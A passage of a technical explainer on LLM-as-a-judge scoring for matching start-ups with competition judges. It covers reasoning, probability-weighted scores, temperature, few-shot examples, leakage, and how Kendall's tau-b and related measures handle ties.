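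For models without this training, written reasoning has had mixed results. The broadest evidence comes from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (*LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, 2024) tested 11 models on it with prompts that told them not to explain their answers. They then asked nine of the models to think step by step and found no consistent gain. On English-to-German translations, reasoning raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.08 to 0.18 for a small Llama model, but only from 0.14 to 0.16 for a larger one. On Chinese-to-English translations, the larger model's correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.13.

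Reasoning seems to help more when the prompt is vague. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o criteria and a model answer, the correlation was 0.664 without reasoning and 0.666 with it. When they removed the criteria and the model answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. The reasoning may have supplied criteria missing from the prompt. Adding the criteria to the prompt worked better and takes less computation.

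Step-by-step reasoning also helps when the task has steps to check. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to physics questions. When the model had no official solution to consult, its average error fell from 18.5% of the available marks to 10.8% if it reasoned step by step first. Much of the benefit probably came from catching wrong calculations, and judging the fit between an investor and a start-up involves few calculations.

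*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made weaker models much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), however, found closer agreement with human annotations when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. That order also reduced each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, because the model could be stopped after the score.

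The results for trained reasoning are better, at least in small models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on made the 4-billion-parameter model 10.5 percentage points more accurate at picking the better of two responses and took less than twice the computation. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt gained only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

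More capable models may gain less from reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw no change in accuracy when they reduced their ten models' reasoning effort from medium to low, but the task was easy because the prompt included the correct answer and the models only had to check another answer against it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found about the same agreement among five leading models with reasoning on or off. But agreement among models doesn't show which setting was closer to human opinion.

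### From digit probabilities to a score

The simplest readout records the most probable digit. It throws away everything else the model calculated, which can hide a real difference between two matches:

| Digit | Probability for match A | Probability for match B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Most probable digit** | **4** | **4** |
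| **Probability-weighted average** | **3.6** | **4.3** |

The weighted average multiplies each digit by its probability and adds the results. For match A that is 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.6. For match B it is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.3. B therefore scores higher than A, even though 4 is the most probable digit for both.

These finer differences carry information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readouts on pairs of responses with known human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9, the most probable digit produced a tie in 17% of the pairs. In those tied pairs, the averages were higher for the right response 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

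Written reasoning tends to remove the advantage. After a model writes reasoning that supports a 4, it usually puts almost all the probability on 4, so the two readouts give nearly the same number. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's digit probabilities was 10% of the length of the scale without reasoning and 4% with it. When they used the average to score responses, results were better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

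The average is only meaningful if the model was about to write a digit. If the most likely next token is "The", the digit probabilities describe an answer the model would hardly ever give at that point. Narayanan therefore summed the probabilities of the five digits before calculating any average, and the total never fell below 0.9997. Narayanan also checked that each digit was a single token. On a scale from 0 to 100, some models split a score such as 85 into two tokens, which makes the calculation harder.

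Some providers don't reveal any token probabilities. G-Eval, an early method for scoring text with GPT-4, got around this by averaging 20 sampled answers, according to the overview *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to its probability, and temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For match A, the chance of a 4 is 50% at temperature 1 and 69% at temperature 0.5. This chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, so temperature 0 amounts to recording the most probable digit.

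A single run at temperature 1 is a noisy way to compare matches A and B. It would put B ahead 56% of the time, tie them 35% and put A ahead 9%. Over many runs, the average scores would approach 3.6 for A and 4.3 for B, so repeated sampling estimates the weighted average without access to the probabilities. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the 0.7 gap is 0.44 with five runs per match and 0.22 with 20.

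Averaging as few as five runs can help. In the study by Yamauchi and colleagues, the average of five GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.635 for one score at temperature 0. Taking the median or the most common of the five scores improved the correlation less, since both are usually whole numbers and lose the finer differences that an average keeps.

A higher temperature makes individual scores less stable, but their averages can still rank the items about as well. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test with five runs at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of an item's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the rank correlation between the average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88. The 30 items came from three widely separated levels, so they were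 easy to rank. Matches of similar quality would need more runs.

Temperature 0 removes most but not all of this variation, because the way a provider batches requests and routes them through the model can change the probabilities slightly. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark each of 60 sets of physics essays six times at temperature 0. No set received the same total every time, and some totals varied by as much as 15 marks out of 100.

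The order was much more stable than the marks. The correlation between the rankings from different runs was 0.82 without marking guidance and 0.85 with it. But the average correlation with the human ranking was only 0.15 without guidance and -0.03 with it, so the model kept producing much the same wrong order. Averaging repeated runs can only reduce errors that change from run to run, so it would not correct a model that consistently overrates famous employers.

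### Comparing two matches side by side

Instead of scoring each match alone, a prompt can show the model two competition judges and ask which one suits the start-up better. The model then doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 3 means. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the better response 90.5% of the time this way, compared with 88.0% when it scored each response separately. A small Llama model did worse side by side, falling from 79.3% to 68.6%. (These figures use averaged probabilities and no written reasoning.)

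The order in which two options appear can affect a model's choice more than their difference in quality does. In the résumé study by Roy and colleagues, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Other models tend to pick the first option. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) counts a preference only if both answers agree.

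A side-by-side question can also make a small difference look decisive. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at temperature 1, using responses of nearly equal quality. The two models' average scores for the responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the models still picked winners. About 14% of the verdicts went against the majority for their question. Some of those reversals may reflect the order of the responses, which also varied between runs, rather than chance. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

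The number of prompts grows quickly with the number of matches. On the smallest Harvard track, with 19 ventures and 66 competition judges, scoring every possible match once takes 1,254 prompts, ignoring conflicts of interest. Comparing every pair of judges for each venture takes 40,755 prompts, or 81,510 if each pair is presented in both orders. Sorting methods can reduce the number by skipping comparisons whose results follow from earlier answers, but they depend on the model answering consistently.

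Assignment software also needs a number for every match, so the organiser has to convert the verdicts into scores. One option is the share of comparisons a judge wins, but this only ranks judges within a venture. The best of 66 poor matches would get the same score as the best of 66 excellent ones, and an algorithm that adds up scores across ventures would treat the two as equally good.

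## What one or several rated examples change

The prompts discussed so far describe the task in words. A prompt can also include matches that people have already rated, in the hope that the model will rate a new match by the same standard. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model doesn't change. The examples shift the probabilities of the next token only while they are in the prompt, so the program has to send them again with every match.

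### The three settings

For the diagnostics investor and the hospital-software start-up, a zero-shot prompt, with no rated match, could read:

> Rate how well the judge's expertise fits the venture, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Output only a number.
>
> Venture: scheduling software for hospitals. Judge: ten years at a medical-device company, now invests in diagnostics. Rating:

A one-shot prompt adds exactly one rated match:

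> Rate how well the judge's expertise fits the venture, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Output only a number.
>
> Venture: an app that teaches children to read. Judge: former primary-school teacher, now runs an education fund. Rating: 5
>
> Venture: scheduling software for hospitals. Judge: ten years at a medical-device company, now invests in diagnostics. Rating:

A few-shot prompt adds two or more:

> Rate how well the judge's expertise fits the venture, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Output only a number.
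>
> Venture: an app that teaches children to read. Judge: former primary-school teacher, now runs an education fund. Rating: 5
>
> Venture: drought-resistant seeds for small farms. Judge: lawyer who negotiates film contracts. Rating: 1
>
> Venture: scheduling software for hospitals. Judge: ten years at a medical-device company, now invests in diagnostics. Rating:

"Few" has no fixed upper limit. The Harvard study used two examples, while other researchers use ten or more, and some call prompts with dozens of examples "many-shot".

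### What an example can convey

In the one-shot prompt, a single digit follows the word "Rating", which makes the model more likely to answer with only a digit. The example also shows one match that the raters gave a 5. But the judge in that match has both taught children and invested in education, so the example doesn't show which of the two earned the 5. A second example, with an education investor who had never taught and got a 3, would suggest that the raters care about hands-on experience.

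One rated example fixes at most one point on the scale. The quality of fit can be pictured as a line that four boundaries divide into the ratings 1 to 5. A match rated 5 shows that one spot on the line lies above the top boundary, but not where that boundary is. Similarly, a match rated 1 shows only that one spot lies below the bottom boundary. With both in the prompt, the model still has to infer what separates a 2 from a 3 or a 3 from a 4. Five examples, one per rating, would illustrate every rating but still not show the exact boundaries. Obvious examples, such as the reading app and the film lawyer, are the least informative because a model would probably have given those two matches a 5 and a 1 anyway.

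### Changes of scale and changes of order

An example that makes the model equally stricter or more lenient with every match has no effect on a rank correlation. It can only raise the correlation by changing the order of some matches or by breaking ties. The table shows four invented matches, first with the scores a model gives without examples and then with three possible effects of adding some:

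| | Human rating | No examples | All scores one point lower | One tie group broken up | Match A corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Match B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Match C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Match D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Comparisons in the human order** | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Comparisons in the opposite order** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Tied comparisons** | | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

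Lowering every score by a point brings the model's average closer to the human average but doesn't change the result of any of the six comparisons. Misinterpreting the scale alone therefore doesn't reduce a model's correlation to zero.

When scores are rounded to whole numbers, a rated example can change tau-b without changing how the model ranks the matches. Suppose the model's probability-weighted averages for two matches are 3.6 and 4.3, which both round to 4. If the example lowers both averages by 0.2, they round to 3 and 4, and breaking the tie can raise tau-b. Calculating tau-b from the unrounded averages avoids this problem.

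Studies that convert a model's scores to the human scale afterwards isolate the effect of changing the scale. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), 14 of 17 conversion methods brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings, but the median tau-b was 0.450 both before and after. A conversion can also lower tau if it merges levels. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), one model's tau for the completeness of summaries fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after a conversion turned many of its 5s into 4s.

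A conversion also can't separate a good essay from an average one if the model gave both the same whole number. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 student essays from 1 to 6 without examples. Their scores clustered in the middle, averaging 4.00 for essays that humans scored 6 and 2.15 for those that humans scored 1. The best model's agreement with the human scores was 0.604, where 1 is perfect. Converting a single model's scores using 100 human-scored essays gave an agreement of 0.538 on the remaining essays, and even 400 essays gave only 0.601.

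An example in the prompt influences the model before it chooses a digit, so it could in principle lead the model to give the two essays different scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that human-rated items were more useful as examples in the prompt than as data for a conversion. The conversion was unreliable with fewer than about 40 rated items.

Examples often help a model use the rating scale without improving how it ranks the items. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They asked models to predict how well each of 793 reading-test questions separates strong students from weak ones, and compared the predictions with figures from real students. The questions covered four levels of English, and the student figures tend to be higher at the lower levels. The examples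 in each prompt came from the same level as the new question.

| Model | Examples | Rank correlation over all questions | Rank correlation within a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0.261 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | -0.140 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0.176 | -0.012 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | -0.043 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 0.231 | 0.010 |
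| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 0.296 | 0.057 |

The figures for four examples are averages over three different sets of examples. The overall correlation rose for every model, because the examples showed what values are typical at each level. Within a level, four examples made the order slightly worse for all three models, and eight made little difference. The same could happen in a start-up competition with several tracks. If human ratings are higher in one track than another, and each prompt uses examples from the track being scored, the overall tau-b can rise without the model getting any better at choosing judges within a track. Organisers should therefore also calculate the correlation separately for each track.

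Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, also found that agreement in value can rise while agreement in order falls. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate the relevance of documents from 0 to 4. In one collection, agreement with the human labels rose from 4.1 without examples to 13.7 with one and 15.2 with two, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then used the model's labels to rank 28 search systems and compared the result with the ranking from human labels. Kendall's tau was 0.852 without examples, 0.862 with one and 0.825 with two. These values are high because each system's position depends on many documents, which averages out errors on single ones. Adding the earlier conversation to the one-shot prompt raised agreement in value to 20.2 but lowered tau to 0.630.

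Examples may greatly increase exact agreement with human ratings with little improvement in ranking. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), one example for each possible rating barely improved agreement on most tasks, but it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement on the fluency of summaries from 4.5% to 35.6%. Fluency ratings can be mostly 5s, as in the data Haldar and colleagues used, so the model may just have learned to give more 5s. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that four examples improved nearly all the models it tested, and attributes this to the models' score distributions moving closer to the human ones.

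### Copying and surface resemblance

Examples can also distort scores. Researchers found in 2021 that GPT-3, an early large language model, tended to repeat the label that was most common among its examples and the label that came last. The last rating in the few-shot prompt above is a 1, so a model that tends to repeat the last label would score the hospital match lower than if the two examples were swapped. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies earlier scores that remain in a model's context, compares the problem to anchoring in people, whose estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one.

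If the pull is equally strong for every match, it mainly changes the scale, although it can create ties by rounding different scores to the same digit. A pull that varies between matches is worse because it changes the order. This can happen when the model responds to superficial similarity. For example, if the prompt shows a surgical-robot start-up paired with a surgeon and rated 5, the model might also give a 5 to a surgeon paired with a start-up that sells payroll software to hospitals, because both matches mention surgeons and medicine.

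Scoring the same matches again with the examples in reverse order is a simple way to check whether the order affects the ranking. If many matches change places, it does, and averaging each match's two scores should reduce the effect.

### Ways to choose the examples

The simplest option is to use the same rated examples in every prompt. The program can instead draw a new random set for each match or look up the rated matches most similar to the new one. Organisers can also choose examples that cover the rating scale, such as one for each rating.

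A fixed set of examples has an advantage for ranking because the model sees the same examples before every match, so a general pull towards high or low scores affects them all. With random or nearest examples, one match might follow two examples rated 5 and the next might follow two rated 2, and part of the difference between their scores could come from the examples. But nearest examples show the model how people rated similar cases, which a fixed set often can't do.

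In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a blog post from the evaluation-software company Ragas, Es (2025) compared these options for nine models. Each model decided whether about 200 answers covered the points in an expert's notes, and people had already marked each answer as a pass or a fail. The scores are F1 values out of 100, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

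| Model | No examples | Fixed | Random | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
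| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

The choice of model mattered more than how the examples were chosen. Larger models that reason before answering gained up to nine points, GPT-4o hardly changed, and two small models lost between five and 13 points. Fixed examples beat random ones for seven of the nine models. One would expect this if changing the examples adds noise, but with about 200 answers, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

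The evidence from résumé screening is harder to interpret. In *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) had two small open-weight models sort Japanese résumés into high and low quality, given 3 to 20 examples. They chose example résumés that were typical of the whole collection, that differed widely, or that each represented a cluster of similar ones. They worried that showing only good résumés would bias the model, so they also tried sets in which 30% were poor. No selection method was consistently best. One model did best with three typical résumés when GPT-5.2 supplied the correct answers, but with five varied ones when GPT-5.1 supplied them.

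They also reported only the best result from all combinations of method, number and type of example. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 6.8 percentage points over the zero-shot prompt. With so many combinations tried, the smallest gains could be due to luck, though the largest probably aren't. Other language models supplied the correct answers, so the gains don't show whether examples bring a model's answers closer to recruiters' judgments, only that they can bring them closer to another model's.

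### More examples

The first example often helps the most. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) had a small Llama model decide whether documents were relevant to a search query, using randomly chosen examples from the same query. In one collection, F1 (maximum 1) rose from 0.760 without examples to 0.835 with one, 0.854 with two and 0.856 with three.

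Results were better still when all the examples were relevant documents, so a balanced set isn't always best. But in a collection with long documents, F1 fell from 0.768 with one such example to 0.732 with three. The paper attributes such losses to long prompts, because models don't use all parts of them equally well. Match scoring could have the same problem, because each example adds a full venture description and a full judge profile.

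The gain from the first example may not carry over to match scoring either. An example from the same query shows what that searcher wants. The closest equivalent in match scoring would be a rated judge for the same start-up, and the organisers of the Harvard competition would have needed at least one for each of the 101 ventures. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) mention earlier advice to use many examples from the same query, but consider this impractical when there are many queries to judge.

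Adding examples after the first few can help, hurt or make no difference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated short stories on qualities such as empathy and engagement. Its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.573 with five examples, 0.606 with seven and 0.578 with ten. The test had fewer than 80 stories, so these differences are too small to show that seven examples is best.

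The effect of adding examples also depends on how hard the items are. Jayarao and colleagues reported separate results for easy and hard chat questions, on which a model had to pick the better of two responses. With reasoning mode off, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 60.1% with no examples to 69.4% with seven. On the easy questions, it fell from 95.1% to 92.0% with three examples and to 94.3% with seven. With reasoning on and no examples, the model scored 78.8% on the hard questions and 96.1% on the easy ones.

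For strong models without reasoning, a single example may mostly reduce random variation. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four responses by scoring each from 1 to 10. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with an example of a good response and 73.8% with an example of a bad one. An example from an unrelated category also gave 72.4%, so the example's content seems to have mattered little. When they averaged eight scores for each response, accuracy rose to 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with the example of a bad response. However, the example's score came from GPT-5.4, so it couldn't convey a human standard.

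Even when the prompt includes examples with human scores, a model's marks can still differ from human ones. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), two recent models, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, marked solutions to mathematics problems after seeing one high-scoring and one low-scoring student solution to the same problem. They gave exactly the human mark to 58.5% of AI-written solutions, but to only 38% to 39% of real students' solutions.

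Many more examples can make a model's scores more consistent. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 rated answers to school mathematics problems. The more examples the prompt contained, the more often two runs produced the same score. But GPT-4o had written the ratings in those examples itself, and the study measured agreement between runs rather than agreement with people.

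### Keeping the examples out of the test

The examples must not be among the matches used to calculate the correlation, because the model could copy their ratings. The risk is greatest with nearest examples, because if the new match is still in the pool of rated matches, the search will find the match itself and every prompt will contain the correct answer. Very similar matches, such as the same competition judge paired with a very similar start-up, can also leak information. Chen and colleagues avoided this by never taking an example from the same reading task as the new question.

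A second kind of leak occurs when researchers try several sets of examples and report only the highest correlation. If a model's scores were unrelated to the human ratings, chance alone would typically put tau-b about 0.07 away from zero with 105 matches. The highest tau-b from ten sets would average about 0.10 if the results were independent. Results from the same model are usually similar, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the highest result would still overstate the model's agreement with the human ratings.

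In the study of short stories, the researchers picked the combination of model and prompt with the highest correlation for each of five qualities. The selected combinations had an average correlation of 0.644 on the same stories, compared with 0.606 for the best single combination. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the same ratings were used to select the combinations and to test them. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the examples on one part of the ratings and calculating the correlation on another, or by settling on the examples before looking at any results.

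Leakage is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlations at Harvard, because copied ratings would normally raise a correlation. Even if both few-shot examples came from the 105 rated matches and stayed in the test, they would have affected only 207 of the 5,460 comparisons, or just under 4%.

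## How Kendall's tau-b is computed when many scores are equal

A five-point scale gives many matches the same score, so a rank correlation needs a rule for ties. Language models often produce more ties by using only a few of the available scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) measured how often programs that score translations gave equal scores to two German translations of the same English passage. GPT-4, prompted without examples, did so for 70% of the pairs, compared with about 1% for two programs that output decimal scores.

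### Counting the comparisons

A comparison of two matches is concordant if the model and the humans give the higher score to the same match, and discordant if they give it to different matches. It is tied if the humans, the model or both give the two matches equal scores. With n matches there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

Eight matches are too few for a real test, but they keep the arithmetic short:

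| Match | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Model score | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They produce 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons. In the grid below, C means concordant, D means discordant, H means tied in the human ratings and M means tied in the model's scores.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
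| **1** | C | M | C | C | M | C | C |
| **2** | | H | M | M | D | M | C |
| **3** | | | C | C | M | C | C |
| **4** | | | | M | D | M | C |
| **5** | | | | | H | M | C |
| **6** | | | | | | C | C |
| **7** | | | | | | | H |

There are 14 concordant comparisons, 2 discordant ones, 3 tied in the human ratings and 9 tied in the model's scores. Both discordant comparisons involve match 6, which the humans rated 4 and the model rated 3. No comparison is tied on both sides.

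### From the counts to the coefficient

The oldest version of the coefficient, now called tau-a, subtracts the number of discordant comparisons from the number of concordant ones and divides by the total, which gives (14 − 2)/28 = 0.43. Ties stop tau-a from reaching 1. A model that copied all eight human scores exactly would have 25 concordant comparisons and three ties, so its tau-a would be 0.89.

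Tau-b corrects for this by treating each comparison as a data point with two numbers, one for the humans and one for the model. The humans' number is +1 if they scored the second match higher, −1 if they scored it lower and 0 if they scored the two equally. The model's number follows the same rule. The product of the two numbers is +1 for a concordant comparison, −1 for a discordant one and 0 for a tie, so the products add up to C − D.

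An ordinary correlation divides such a sum by the square root of the two sides' sums of squares, multiplied together. Here every +1 or −1 has a square of 1, so each side's sum of squares is simply the number of comparisons that side did not tie. (Subtracting a mean is unnecessary, because including each comparison in both directions makes the mean zero and doubles the top and bottom of the fraction equally.) The result is

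τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

where

- C is the number of concordant comparisons and D the number of discordant ones;
- n₀ is the total number of comparisons, n(n − 1)/2;
- n₁ is the number of comparisons in which the humans gave equal scores, whether or not the model did too;
- n₂ is the number in which the model gave equal scores, whether or not the humans did too.

When t matches share a score, they form t(t − 1)/2 tied pairs. The human raters gave the scores 2, 4 and 5 twice each, so n₁ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The model gave three 3s and four 4s, so n₂ = 3 + 6 = 9. Tau-b is therefore 12/√(25 × 19) = 12/21.79 = 0.55.

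Tau-b is the geometric mean of two simpler fractions. The model ordered 12 more pairs correctly than incorrectly, which is 0.48 of the 25 pairs that the humans rated differently and 0.63 of the 19 pairs that the model scored differently. Tau-b is the square root of 0.48 × 0.63. It therefore falls when the model gives equal scores to matches that the humans rated differently, or different scores to matches that they rated equally.

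The Python library SciPy calculates tau-b by default, using an equivalent formula, (P − Q)/√((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)). P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant comparisons. T counts comparisons tied only in the first list and U those tied only in the second, so neither includes comparisons tied in both lists. Substituting n₁ and n₂ for T and U gives a wrong answer whenever some comparisons are tied in both lists.

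### What a tie costs

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out all 12 tied pairs and divides by the remaining 16, which gives (14 − 2)/(14 + 2) = 0.75. Tau-a gives 0.43 for the same scores because it counts every tied pair in the denominator. Tau-b's denominator falls between the two, so it gives 0.55.

Gamma is risky for an LLM judge because a model can raise it by giving most matches the same score. Suppose a model gives a 4 to matches 1 to 7 and a 5 to match 8. It has six concordant comparisons and no discordant ones, so gamma is a perfect 1, even though the model's scores don't rank the other seven matches against each other. Tau-b is only 6/√(25 × 7) = 0.45, but it still depends on a single score. If the model had given its only 5 to match 1, the worst of the eight, tau-b would have been −0.53.

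A harsher rule counts every tie by the model as an error. An annual contest for translation-scoring programs used such a rule in several years between 2010 and 2020. It subtracted D and the number of the model's ties from C, then divided the result by the number of comparisons that the humans did not tie. For the eight matches, this gives (14 − 2 − 9)/25 = 0.12. In the data Deutsch and colleagues studied, GPT-4 ranked first of 18 scoring methods for English-to-German translation on tau-b, with 0.322, but 15th under the harsher rule, with −0.367. Breaking GPT-3.5's ties at random could have raised its score under the harsher rule from −0.344 to about 0.15.

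Random tie-breaking, by contrast, lowers tau-b on average. If coin tosses broke the model's nine ties in the worked example, C − D would stay at 12 on average, but the denominator would grow to √(25 × 28), so tau-b would fall from 0.55 to an average of 0.45. A tie therefore lowers tau-b less than a random guess does on average. This seems right for match scoring, since the organiser can at least see from a tie that the model does not distinguish between the two matches.

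Deutsch and colleagues' main objection to tau-b is that it gives no credit for correctly predicting a tie. In their example, humans score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets a single comparison wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to all six pairs that the humans tied. The two programs have almost the same tau-b, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau-b with the share of comparisons that a program gets right, including ties it shares with the humans. This share is 0.93 for the first program and 0.60 for the second.

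When ties are common, the replacement gives too much credit to a program that scores every translation the same. In the English-to-German data, such a program would have been right on 53% of comparisons, while the best real one reached only 60.5%. Rewarding shared ties also matters less in match scoring, because if two competition judges suit a start-up equally well, the organiser loses nothing when the model scores one higher.

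Tau-b is also limited when the model and the human raters differ in how often they use each score. The model in the worked example gave three 3s, four 4s and one 5. Even the best possible ordering of those eight scores would give only 18 concordant comparisons and a tau-b of 18/21.79 = 0.83. The observed 0.55 is better judged against 0.83 than against 1. A finer readout, such as the probability-weighted average, would break most of the model's ties and remove much of this limit.

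### When every score is the same

If a model gives every match a 4, all its comparisons are ties. Then n₂ equals n₀, so the denominator and C − D are both zero. Tau-b is therefore undefined, and software usually reports "NaN" ("not a number"). The model's scores contain no ranking to compare with the human one. Recording the result as 0 would confuse this model with one that spreads its scores at random over the whole scale.

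In the Harvard study, Xi and colleagues report a tau-b for each of the three prompts, so GPT-4o must have used at least two different scores with each prompt, even if it gave nearly every match the same score.

### Other measures and the questions they answer

Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and then calculates Pearson's correlation on the ranks. Equal scores share the average of the ranks they cover. In the worked example, the model's three 3s each get rank 2, its four 4s each get rank 5.5, and the 5 gets rank 8. Tau-b counts how many comparisons come out in the wrong order, while rho also considers how far out of place a match is.

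Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so it can be high when the general trend is right even if neighbouring items are often in the wrong order. It can be lower when the order is perfect but the scores follow a curve rather than a straight line. It is also sensitive to outliers. When Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to a set of noisy scores, Pearson's correlation was 0.99 and Kendall's was only 0.82. This problem is milder on a scale from 1 to 5, where no score can be very far from the rest.

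Cohen's kappa asks how often the two sides give exactly the same score, after allowing for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of exact agreement. P_e is the share expected if the model and human scores kept their respective frequencies but were assigned independently. In the worked example, the model gives the human score on matches 5 and 8, so P_o is 0.25. P_e is 0.20, which gives a kappa of only 0.06. Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores.

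The table applies these measures to three models. The first is the one from the worked example. The second scores every match one point too high, giving 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 where the humans give 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. The third gives a 4 to every match in the worked example.

| Measure | Question it answers | Worked example | One point too high | Always a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | What is the net share of all comparisons in the human order? | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
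| Tau-b | How well do the orders agree, allowing for ties on each side? | 0.55 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Gamma | How well do the orders agree where neither side has a tie? | 0.75 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Spearman's rho | How closely do the ranks agree? | 0.62 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Pearson's correlation | How closely do the scores follow a straight line? | 0.61 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | How often are the scores identical, beyond chance? | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
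| Kappa with quadratic weights | How close are the scores, if large misses count most? | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The model that is one point too high never gives the same score as the humans, so its kappa is below zero, yet its tau-b is perfect. The human scores in that column stop at 4 because the model can't go above 5. If they included 5s, the model would give a 5 to matches that humans rated 4 and to those they rated 5. With the human scores from the worked example, these extra ties would lower its tau-b to 0.92.

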